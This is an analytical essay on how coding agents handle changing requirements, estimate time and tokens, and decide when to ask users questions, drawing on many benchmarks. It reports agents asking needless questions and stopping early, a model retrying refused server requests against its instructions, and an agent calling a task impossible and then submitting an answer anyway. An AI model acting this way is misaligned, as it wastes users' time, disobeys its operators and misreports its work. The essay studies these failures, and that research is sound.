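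Some inputs would be harder to record than a file. The user might announce a decision in chat, or the list might depend on whether a server is running. The harness would need a version for each of these facts and a way to look up the current one. It would also need a rule for how much to record. If it recorded every file the agent had read, a corrected typo in any of them could trigger a new plan, but if it recorded too little, it would miss real changes.

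A harness could instead ask a model whether a plan still fits the facts. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) tests this approach on personal assistants, using the STALE benchmark. When a model was asked to list the assumptions in open-ended draft answers, it found only 6 to 38% of the outdated ones, because such answers seldom state their assumptions. The paper's system, StateAuditor, therefore also checks the draft against each fact that has changed. This raised the overall score from 68.6% for the previous version to 73.6%. A similar check could help a coding agent when nobody has recorded a plan's inputs, but it relies on a model's judgement, whereas PlanFence compares IDs.

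Wu and colleagues suggest a ledger that marks each requirement as active, replaced or cancelled, so that the agent plans only from the active ones. They haven't tested it. The ledger would still need links to the to-do list. Without them, the agent could cancel the backup rule in the ledger but leave "test the switch" on the list.

Revising the list also doesn't undo finished work. The code for the switch is already in the billing service, so the agent would need to add an item for removing it. Changing code can also break behaviour that already works. In Feng, Wu and colleagues' *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly requested behaviour at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of previously working requirements failed a later check.

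### When to make a new plan

An agent could avoid most outdated plans by making a new plan before every action. But this takes time and money, and an agent that keeps changing its plan may never make much progress on any one plan.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, express the trade-off as a comparison. An agent should make a new plan only when

expected benefit > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

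The expected benefit is how much better the agent would do with a new plan than with its current one. C_tokens is the cost of the text the model generates, C_latency is the harm from the delay, and C_noise is the harm from changing direction too often. This last term rises with the frequency of replanning and the share of poor plans. The benefit of a new plan tends to grow as the situation moves away from what the current plan assumed, and it can jump after a surprise.

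One study tested how often an agent should replan by running Llama-3.3-70B in a game similar to Minecraft and in a search through a network with hidden connections. The agent did best in both when it planned at intermediate intervals. Planning before every action made it perform worse, and in the network search it also made the agent retrace its steps most often. Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because they often planned every time or never. Training worked better. A model with 8 billion parameters that learned when to plan slightly outperformed the untrained 70-billion-parameter model and generated 85% less text. These models are old by current standards, and games are very different from software projects, so the best interval for a coding agent could be quite different.

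Results from other tasks also favour keeping a plan until there is a reason to change it. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that, on well-defined data tasks, planning the whole task and replanning only when needed was as accurate as planning one step at a time and used fewer tokens. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) points out that replanning takes time away from acting for agents in physical or simulated spaces.

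The best evidence for coding is *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model fix bugs in real projects. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, fix it and test the fix. Agents solved more problems with this plan than with no plan, and reminding them of it every five steps helped further. But they did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Although the poor plans had missing, extra or reordered steps rather than outdated facts, the result suggests a risk in repeating a to-do list to an agent without checking that the list is current.

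As a compromise, PlanFence leaves a plan alone until one of its declared inputs changes. The check is fairly fast. In replayed workflows on a simulated mobile network, it delayed each protected action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, compared with about 600 milliseconds for a typical model call in the live runs. Announcing every change to every agent took only 52 milliseconds per action when changes were rare, but 1,196 milliseconds when they were most frequent. Requirements in a coding project usually change far less often than an agent acts, so announcements might be enough if the harness compares each one with the inputs recorded for the plan. Chen and colleagues did not test an agent that replans before every action, so they can't say how much time or accuracy PlanFence gains over that approach.

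Allowing only one new plan also causes problems when the facts keep changing. With a two-second replanning delay and an average of two relevant changes per second, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. When the changes affected only an unrelated fact, it completed all 30. In nine live runs, the requirement changed again while the model was preparing its new action, and PlanFence blocked all nine. A coding agent might take several minutes to revise a long to-do list, and a user who edited the requirements again during that time would trigger the same block. The harness could allow another attempt, but the agent would then spend more time planning.

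## Time estimates that assume human workers

Plans and to-do lists often include a time estimate for each item. In the billing example, the agent finished the first phase in three hours and then estimated two weeks for a second phase of about the same size. Developers describe similar gaps in real projects, such as a phase that an agent estimated would take six to eight hours and finished in about ten minutes.

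### Two ways to measure an estimate

The *estimate ratio* is the predicted duration divided by the actual duration, which is wall-clock time measured outside the agent. A ratio of 4 means a fourfold overestimate, and a ratio of 0.5 means the work took twice as long as predicted.

If the second billing phase also takes three hours, the ratio of estimated to actual time is 112, because two weeks contain 336 hours. If the agent meant ten working days of eight hours each, the ratio is about 27. Agents rarely specify in their plans whether they mean calendar time or working time, so ratios from anecdotes are rough.

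The ratio doesn't show whether an agent can tell long tasks from short ones. For that, researchers collect many estimates and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log(predicted time) = α + β × log(actual time)

The slope β is the *compression exponent*. If it is 1, a task that takes ten times as long gets an estimate ten times as long. If it is 0, the estimates don't vary with the actual time. The table shows three invented agents estimating the same three tasks, with times in minutes.

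| Agent | Task that takes 10 | Task that takes 40 | Task that takes 160 | Average ratio | Typical miss | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 120 | 480 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 40 | 80 | 160 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 80 | 80 | 80 | 2 | 3.2 | 0 |

The averages are geometric means, calculated by multiplying the three numbers and taking the cube root. The typical miss counts a twofold underestimate as an error of 2, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel out. Agents B and C have the same average ratio, but only B's estimates help a user choose between the tasks. Agent A's estimates are wrong every time despite its perfect exponent, but a user who noticed the pattern could correct them by dividing by three.

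### Minutes predicted, seconds needed

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave four models 68 short tasks, such as writing a small program, summarising a text or solving a logic puzzle. Each model estimated how long a task would take and then did it, usually in 1 to 90 seconds. The median ratio of estimated to actual time was 6.11 for GPT-5 and 3.60 for GPT-4o. Two small open models on local hardware tended to underestimate, with median ratios of 0.78 and 0.55, and their estimates had no reliable relation to the actual times.

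A model that estimates durations poorly might still be able to judge which of two tasks will take longer. On random pairs the models were almost always right, but the differences were large and easy to guess. Garikaparthi therefore picked 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder finished sooner. For example, FizzBuzz, a beginner's programming exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while the supposedly simpler job of swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds. GPT-5 chose correctly in 2 of the 11 pairs (18%), which suggests that it relied on apparent difficulty. The evidence is thin, though, because the two times differed by less than 10% in four of the pairs, and GPT-4o did about as well as chance.

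Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six jobs that needed tools, including building a web page and tidying up old code, and reports that their time estimates were off by a factor of five to ten. That range fits GPT-5 fairly well. Its runs took 41 to 75 seconds, and five of its six estimates were 5.9 to 9.5 times too long (the other was 26 times too long). GPT-4o's errors don't fit the range, because four of its runs took about ten minutes and it had underestimated three of those.

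Newer models have superseded GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and few real coding jobs are over in a minute.

### One guess for two different agents

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested longer jobs in the harnesses that people actually use. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, given only the compiled program and its documentation. Each agent had to give a time estimate in minutes on the first line of its output.

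Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and worked for 85, a ratio of 1.16. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and worked for 17.5, a ratio of 4.12. Both models guessed roughly an hour and a half for nearly everything, and Opus's ratio was better because it happened to work for about that long. The compression exponents were 0.24 for Opus and 0.19 for GPT-5.5. At 0.24, a run ten times as long came with an estimate only about 1.7 times as long. On runs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated about as badly as GPT-5.5 did.

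A high estimate ratio can also mean that the agent stopped early, not just that its estimate was too long. Neither agent fully rebuilt most of the programs. Opus passed 65.1% of the hidden tests on average and GPT-5.5 passed 60.5%. If GPT-5.5 had worked for another hour, the same estimates would have looked accurate. The effect of stopping early is clearer in a follow-up with newer models, where GPT-5.6 Sol tended to stop after about half an hour and scored 82.0%, while Opus 5 worked for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%.

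Reading the documentation or trying out the program with tools before answering didn't consistently make either model's estimates more accurate, and it made Sol's estimates longer.

### Newer agents come closer

The main AgentTime experiment used 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions that take a minute to research projects that take many hours. Three agents each estimated how long every task would take in one session and did the task in another, with no time limit. Each agent's median estimate was 15 minutes.

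| Agent | Median runtime (minutes) | Estimates that were too long | Average ratio | Typical miss | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (Claude Code) | 13 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Codex) | 10 | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 6 | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 |

These agents still overestimate, but by far less than the factor of 40 in the developers' stories. The bigger problem for Fable 5.1 and Astra is that their errors vary widely. Their average ratios are close to 1 partly because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Fable 5.1's estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.6, so a 30-minute estimate is consistent with an actual time of about 12 to 78 minutes, and many tasks will fall outside that range.

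The exponents are much higher than the 0.24 and 0.19 of the preliminary study, but that doesn't prove that newer models forecast better, because the earlier tasks were all of one kind. An agent that can distinguish an exam question from a research project will get a high exponent on a mixed set of tasks, even if it can't predict which of two similar programs will take longer to rebuild.

The mix of tasks also affects the ratio. Earlier results from the same project came from a set with more short exam questions and counted only runs that scored at least 95%. In those results, the overestimate was 3.1 times for Fable 5 and 9.9 times for Sol, which later averaged about 3 times. A single ratio for a model is therefore of little use without a description of the tasks used to measure it.

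Another reason for caution is that the prompt asked for a number of minutes, while developers complain mostly about estimates in weeks that agents add to planning documents without being asked. An agent may estimate quite differently when filling in "minutes =" than when laying out a project in phases.

### Human durations in the training text

The usual explanation for long estimates is that models learned them from people. Project plans, issue trackers and blog posts are full of database migrations that took three days and features that took a month, and human programmers did nearly all of that work. According to this explanation, the model estimates how long a person would take, even though it will do the job faster.

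Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether models simply repeat human durations when estimating how long they will take themselves. In 4,100 fresh sessions, they asked Fable 5 and Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, so the models were not just repeating human durations. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the answers by only 7 to 11%, so a small change in wording doesn't explain the gap.

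Neither model expected to be faster than a human expert on short tasks, but their estimated advantage grew with task length and reached about tenfold on long ones. Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, would take it 480 minutes and a person 240,000, or about two years of full-time work. Both models expected the human expert to do better, however, on work that involves operating a desktop with a mouse and keyboard.

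The models do adjust for who is doing the work, so the simple version of the explanation is wrong. A weaker version is still possible, in which a model starts from the human figure but doesn't shorten it enough. The wording test can't distinguish this from a model estimating its own speed independently and getting it wrong. When Fable 5 explained its estimates for its own work, it listed the technical steps and didn't mention being an AI agent, which is consistent with both possibilities.

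Scaling human time estimates by any fixed factor would still give poor estimates of an agent's effort. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each of 500 real software problems with the number of tokens that agents used on them. The two rankings agreed only weakly (a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Of the problems that experts put at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

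Some of the error is also unavoidable, because token use varies between runs of the same problem. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times with each model, and the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

### Token estimates err the other way

All eight models in Bai and colleagues' study underestimated how many tokens they would use on coding tasks, even after inspecting the project, so models don't exaggerate every forecast. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39.

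Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found the same bias in estimates made during a run. They recorded five models solving box-pushing puzzles, doing web research, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run to the same model, which had to give a range at every turn for the budget it still needed or declare the task impossible. The budget was tokens in the first three settings, and money, weeks and storage space in the warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges were too low more often than too high.

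The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that ended in failure, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most changed their answer only in the last fifth. Stopping a run as soon as the model answered "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent with this bias would keep working on a repair it couldn't complete long after it should have told someone.

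The ranges that agents estimate are too narrow as well as too low. In tests in *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), agents gave, at the start of each task, a range that should have contained the final token count 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 52.7% of the time.

Human durations in the training text may explain why the same kind of model overestimates minutes and underestimates tokens. People have written a lot about how many days a feature takes but, until recently, almost nothing about how many tokens it takes, so models had no inflated human figure to copy. Another possible explanation is that agents resend their history with every call, and those repeated tokens are easy to overlook. Bai and colleagues found the largest underestimates for input tokens, which include the resent history. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues counted only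 new tokens and still found underestimates. The token studies also used mostly older models than AgentTime, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### No internal clock

The other common explanation is that a model has no sense of time passing. It processes tokens in order, but the order doesn't show whether two tokens were a second or a minute apart. Its speed also depends on things outside the prompt. Garikaparthi's example is 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip and 20 on a home computer.

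GPT-5's results at different settings fit this explanation. Its median ratio fell from 7.78 at the lowest reasoning effort to 3.78 at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes the improvement to the extra reasoning, which made the runs longer and so closer to the estimates. Qwen3-8B underestimated even without reasoning, and it did so by more when it reasoned first, because its estimates left out the reasoning time.

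A clock helps agents judge how long past work took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long 23 finished tasks had taken. The answers were almost exact when a tool reported the elapsed time, and nearly as good without it, because a session contains many other clues, such as file dates, log entries and test reports that end with "Finished in 2.34s". When the researchers removed these clues, Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.38, and those of Fable 5.1 and Astra reached about 2.6. Exam questions accounted for most of the increase for Sol and Astra. On the other tasks, which leave more commands and results in the session, the typical misses were only 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

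A coding agent can thus usually work out how long it has been running if it checks. Using that information is a separate skill, which Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* with a set of conversations called TicToc. In each one, an assistant has looked something up, such as a share price or a published regulation, and the user returns to the subject after a gap. The assistant can look it up again or answer from what it already has. A coding agent faces the same choice about a staging server it last checked on Monday.

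The conversations covered 76 scenarios, each in three versions with gaps of different lengths. Human annotators chose the response they would prefer, and the researchers kept the cases where the annotators clearly agreed. Guessing scores 50% on the paper's measure. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%. Timestamps made many models look things up more often, whether or not people wanted them to. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning cited an actual timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases.

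A reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed examples helped a few of the stronger reasoning models, and training on part of the data helped every model the researchers trained. The models are old by now (GPT-4o, o3 and their contemporaries), and the test concerns when to recheck a fact, not how long a job will take. Still, it shows that telling a model the time is not enough to make it use that information.

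Newer agents can use a clock well when the task calls for it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told agents to work for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. Astra's typical miss was 1.18 in these runs and 2.9 when it had to forecast. An agent can pace itself by checking the time as it works, but it can't use a clock to predict how long future work will take.

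Good timekeeping didn't always mean useful work, either. The researchers read 49 of Astra's punctual runs on tasks other than exam questions. Near the end, the agent was still making progress in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and was running a command that does nothing but wait.

The two explanations probably work together. Without a clock, a model can't learn its own speed from experience, but that alone would produce short guesses as often as long ones. Reliance on human durations could explain why the guesses run long. Experience also doesn't carry over between sessions unless the notes record how long the work took, which may be why the billing agent didn't correct its estimate for the second phase after spending three hours on the first.

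### Do long estimates make agents stop?

Some developers believe that inflated estimates mislead people and also cause agents to stop early. They argue that an agent decides whether to continue by comparing the remaining work with the time or budget available. If it estimates two weeks for a phase that would take twenty minutes, the comparison favours stopping. The agent then asks whether to continue, splits the job into phases that only a human team would need, or calls the full repair "out of scope" and makes a quick patch. The largest jobs are affected most because they get the largest estimates. Users add to the problem when they read "two weeks" and approve only the next phase.

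The evidence supports the argument's premise that agents overestimate their own working time. But the newest agents' errors are modest on average, and a ratio of 1.3 or 1.4 would rarely change a decision about whether to continue. The argument works only if the estimates in weeks that agents write in their plans are much less accurate than the estimates in minutes that they give when asked directly. That may be so, but the AgentTime experiments did not measure it.

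The claim that large jobs suffer most has less support. With compression exponents near 1, the ratio of estimated to actual time hardly changes with the length of the task. In the earlier tests of Fable 5 and Sol, estimates were more accurate for longer tasks than for short ones. But a threefold overestimate adds twenty hours to a ten-hour job and only twenty minutes to a ten-minute one, so large jobs could still suffer more if agents react to the absolute size of the estimate.

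The argument then depends on whether agents compare the remaining work with a budget before they stop. None of these studies tested that directly, and some of the results fit poorly with it. Lin and colleagues' models underestimated the budget they still needed and kept rating tasks they would fail as feasible, so an agent relying on those estimates would continue for too long. A defender of the argument could reply that those budgets were mostly in tokens, and that the models were only making predictions about a recorded run.

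Fable 5.1 also finished early in 89% of runs with the longest period requested for each task, at a median of 0.3 times the requested time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that it mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever length of time the user requests. If an agent stops with hours left because it considers the job done, a long time estimate isn't what made it stop.

Stopping early raises the estimate ratio, so even a strong correlation between long estimates and early stopping would not show that the estimates cause agents to stop. A better test would give an agent the same half-finished project twice, with notes that put the remaining work at twenty minutes in one copy and two weeks in the other. If the agent asked more questions, wrote smaller patches or left work unfinished in the second copy, the longer estimate would be the cause. A similar test could show people the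 two estimates and record how much of the job they approve.

The argument plausibly explains behaviour that developers do see, but nobody has tested whether the time estimates cause agents to stop early. An agent that ends its turn after phase one could also have stopped because of its training or instructions. Some developers recommend banning estimates in weeks from an agent's plans, but this will keep the agent working only if the estimates were what made it stop.

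### When two weeks is the right answer

An estimate that is far too long for the agent's own work can be accurate for the project. If the second billing phase has to wait for the ten-day finance review, a day of checking by a colleague and the next weekly release, two weeks is a good estimate of when customers will be using the new provider, and it would barely change if the agent worked ten times as fast.

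AgentTime timed each task from when the agent received it until the agent's session ended. No one reviewed or deployed the work. The study's ratios therefore measure how well agents forecast their own work, and provide very little evidence of how well they forecast the time to a release.

The usual question, "How long will this take?", makes the problem worse because it doesn't say who is doing the work or what counts as finished. In the wording test, naming a different worker changed the answer by a factor of three or four, so when the user names nobody, the agent has to guess which estimate the user wants. An agent planning a feature for a company may reasonably assume that the company's programmers will build it.

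This defence covers only estimates that include waiting time. If a plan allows ten days for finance to approve something, the user can check that figure and perhaps shorten the wait. But an entry such as "payment endpoints: one week" covers only writing code, so it is wrong if the agent writes that code in fifteen minutes, however long the review takes.

The opposite mistake, counting only the agent's working time, can do as much harm. An agent that answers "about three hours" may be right about its own work, but a user who then promises a customer the new system by tomorrow will be almost two weeks late. A useful answer for the billing project would give both the agent's three hours of work and the roughly two weeks until the change is live, most of which is spent waiting for finance.

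## Asking a person for what the agent could do or find out itself

On day three of the billing project, the agent asked the user to run tests that it had already run itself on day one. This is a needless request: a request to a person for information or action that the agent could obtain itself, within its permissions and at acceptable cost. Three tests identify one:

- **Ability:** could the agent get the answer, or do the task, with the tools it has?
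- **Permission:** is it allowed to?
- **Cost:** would asking cost more than it saves?

A request for help is needless only if the agent could do the task itself, was allowed to, and would have spent less time doing it than waiting for the user. All three conditions were true of running the invoice tests.

An agent can sometimes do the task without an answer to the question it would ask the user. If nobody has said what to call a new internal function, the agent can't look up the user's preference, but it can choose a sensible name and carry on. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, includes a setting where the correct behaviour is to pick a defensible option from the available records without asking.

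Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, grade customer-service agents' questions by a similar standard. A question scores highly only if the task needs the answer, the agent can't find it in the conversation or retrieve it with tools, and the user can supply it. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, describes a case that didn't meet the last condition. An agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and the agent failed all four times. It succeeded on the original version of the request, where it didn't ask.

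### Information, preferences, permission and access

People use the word "question" for several different kinds of request, and the tests apply differently to each.

| What the agent wants | Example from the billing project | When it needn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Which version of the payment library does the service use? | A file, command or document contains the answer |
| A preference | Should invoices list the tax separately? | The user has already chosen, or any reasonable choice will do |
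| Permission | May I delete the old provider's records? | The user has already allowed it |
| Physical or account access | Can you approve the login on your phone? | The agent has its own login for the same job |

Coding agents can usually find information for themselves, but preferences, authorizations and judgements about whether a result is acceptable normally have to come from a person at least once. *JarvisBench* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A task qualifies only if the missing decision belongs to the user, as those three do. Facts that the agent should retrieve or compute don't count.

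Agents make mistakes when they confuse needing information with needing a person's decision or permission. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent finds that a shop has a larger size in stock, but that doesn't mean the customer wants to exchange for it. A coding agent may also know which database records are obsolete without having permission to delete them. Agents make the reverse mistake when they ask for permission they already have. "Shall I run the tests now?" sounds responsible, but it is needless if the user gave permission at the start of the job.

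### What a question costs

In another invented example, the billing agent needs to know which date format the staging server expects. Asking the user takes 10 minutes, including the interruption and the wait. A guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess takes 30 minutes to repair, so guessing adds 0.10 × 30 = 3 minutes on average. Reading the server's configuration file takes one minute and shows the correct format.

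The agent should read the file. If there were no file, it should guess, because guessing would lose an average of 3 minutes, compared with 10 for asking. Asking would be better only if the chance of a wrong guess rose above a third (10 ÷ 30).

Now suppose the agent wants to permanently delete an old customer table. It is 98% sure that nobody uses the table, but if somebody does, the loss would equal 5,000 minutes of work. Deleting without asking loses 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 minutes on average, while asking still takes 10. The agent should ask, even though it is much less likely to be wrong than it was about the date format.

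A lookup may not be enough here. Suppose a one-minute search of the code finds no mention of the table and reduces the risk from 2% to 0.5%. The average cost of going ahead is then 1 + 0.005 × 5,000 = 26 minutes, which is still more than 10. In general, asking is the cheapest option when

A < p × L and A < c + r × L

where A is the cost of asking, p is the chance that a guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is, c is the cost of a lookup, and r is the chance of still being wrong after the lookup. The formula assumes that the person knows the answer. It also leaves out permission. If the user has said never to delete customer data without approval, no estimate of the risk changes that.

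How long the agent waits for a reply depends on when it asks. At midnight the reply might take eight hours, but the agent can leave the question for the user, work on something else and delete the table in the morning if the user agrees. This is better than deleting the table without asking, although the formula would give the opposite result for a wait of 480 minutes.

Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning the value of information, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to papers by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied it to language-model agents, which weighed the expected gain from each question against the effort it would require of the user. In four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. Zhang and colleagues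 tried their own adaptation, but it did not reduce the burden on users, and the agents gained less from their questions. One likely difficulty is that the model has to estimate p itself, so an agent that is confidently wrong will calculate that it doesn't need to ask.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what makes questions a burden. They gave each question a burden score of one point, plus up to one point if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. Two annotators then compared 60 pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, they found the higher-scoring conversation more tiring 75% of the time. Whether the questions were worth asking accounted for nearly all of this, while the number of words in them predicted the annotators' answers little better than chance. This is a small study of customer service, but it suggests that people mind a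 pointless question more than a long one.

Limiting the number of questions is a crude remedy. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only one, two or three questions per task, agents kept 49%, 71% and 80%, respectively, of the improvement they gained from unlimited questions. The benefit also depends heavily on what the model asks. On telephone-support tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

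### Complaints about unneeded questions

Some users find that coding agents ask too many questions. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety and testing report released with the model), Anthropic lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the themes in feedback from its own staff and outside pilot users. The model often paused during interactive work as an agent "to ask unnecessary follow-up questions".

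Anthropic gives no figures for these complaints. It says that none of the feedback is entirely new compared with earlier models and that some of it is inconsistent with trends in its own measurements, but it doesn't specify which. The card is good evidence that some people found the model's questions needless, but it doesn't show how often they were right. It also reports that Opus 4.8 made the opposite error in rare cases, when it kept retrying requests that a server had refused with a "Too Many Requests" error, although its instructions said not to retry.

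*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a coding task that an experienced developer could complete in under 15 minutes. GPT-5-mini asked two clear, useful questions. GPT-5 asked several more, many of them unnecessary, and when it sent a long list of questions, the simulated user answered only two of them.

Counts are available for agents that do other kinds of work. In *PersonaCUABench*, 24% of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. The 76% in the last two groups can't all be counted as needless, because some users had asked to review an action before the agent took it, and agents mostly asked those users for confirmation. *iPrefBench* (2026) tested phone-operating agents on tasks where some missing details were in the user's history and others were known only to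 the user. Between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary, but even the best agent asked for just 44.3% of the details known only to the user.

An agent can ask needless questions and fail to ask necessary ones on the same task. A user who complains about the needless questions may also be getting work based on wrong guesses, which are harder to notice because the agent never mentions them.

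### Gaps that only a person can fill

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (April 2026) tested this by removing information that agents needed. They started with 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve, half of them changes to real software projects and half questions to answer from a database. Human annotators then created three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total, which the researchers call blockers.

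In 42% of the gaps, a value was missing. One task, for example, was to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, with no cutoff for "quick". Another 36% were ambiguous, and 22% were contradictions, such as a question about northern California schools that named southern ones. Every planted gap had to be worth asking about, so the answer could not be in the agent's files or easy to guess. The annotators could not hide a common default such as port 8080, because an experienced developer would try it without asking.

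The agent could ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which used another language model to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question was specifically about one of them, the tool returned the answer. Otherwise it returned "irrelevant question". Each question could fill at most one gap.

The researchers checked that each task could be solved with the answers but almost never without them. They also checked that agents had to start work to find the gaps. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

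The benchmark's score for asking, Ask-F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are about a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Asking about everything leads to a low score. An agent that fills four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives it a score of 14.5%.

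The table gives the results in per cent. In each pair, the left number is for database tasks and the right number is for software tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 / 69 | 38 / 12 | 62 / 36 | 62 / 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 / 88 | 34 / 7 | 60 / 38 | 47 / 57 |
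| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86 / 64 | 17 / 2 | 23 / 31 | 38 / 61 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87 / 72 | 5 / 3 | 15 / 26 | 25 / 69 |

The models could do most of the tasks but didn't ask for the information they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of 1.5 questions per software task, although the typical task was missing more than three pieces of information. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7, but most weren't about the missing information. It sometimes wrote that a database task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway.

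Low precision doesn't necessarily mean the questions were needless. The tool also rejected questions about a real gap if they were too broad, and in a validation test it missed 9% of relevant questions. The benchmark can't show whether an agent avoids asking questions when nothing is missing, because every task has gaps.

Elfeki and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a final bonus for the share of gaps it found. On 30 unseen tasks of each type, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than a list of typical database questions.

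These rewards set a low threshold for asking. A question with a 25% chance of success breaks even (0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1) before the bonus, which lowers the threshold further. This may suit a simulated helper that never gets tired, but a team of busy engineers might want a higher one.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. Opus 4.6 scored 38.3%, well above its average of 25% in the original paper, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable. Developers may also have trained on the 200 public tasks or on similar ones. Still, leading models no longer fail nearly every time they have to ask. Opus 4.8, the model whose pilot users complained of unneeded questions, scored only 35.3%.

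### The same tasks in commercial harnesses

All of those results come from SWE-agent, a research harness whose instructions tell the model that a knowledgeable person is available to help. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) tried the tasks in commercial harnesses that developers use at work. It summarised the earlier results as 80 to 90% of tasks solved with full information and about 30% at best with partial information. The commercial harnesses did worse still with default settings. Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3%, although both had a built-in tool for asking questions. The same two models solve about 40% in SWE-agent on the leaderboard.

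Trinh and colleagues attribute some of the failures to harnesses that discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code. When they added a second tool for asking questions and detailed instructions on when and how to use it, Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Wording such as "you will fail this task if you do not ask" raised Codex's average from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, but raised Claude Code's by only 0.9.

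Claude Code responded better to a different change. The original instructions let the agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code. The researchers replaced this with a rule that an answer implied by the code was not enough to skip the question, and Claude Code's success rate rose by 22% in relative terms.

An instruction that raises scores on this benchmark could easily make an agent more annoying to work with on an ordinary project. The code in these tasks never contains the answer, so an agent loses nothing by asking instead of inferring. Code in an ordinary project contains many answers, and the same instruction would lead the agent to make needless requests.

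### Finding the questions that matter

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tries to filter out redundant questions before anyone has to answer them. The method keeps a question only if it concerns behaviour the program must have, the requirement doesn't already answer it, and different answers would make the program behave differently.

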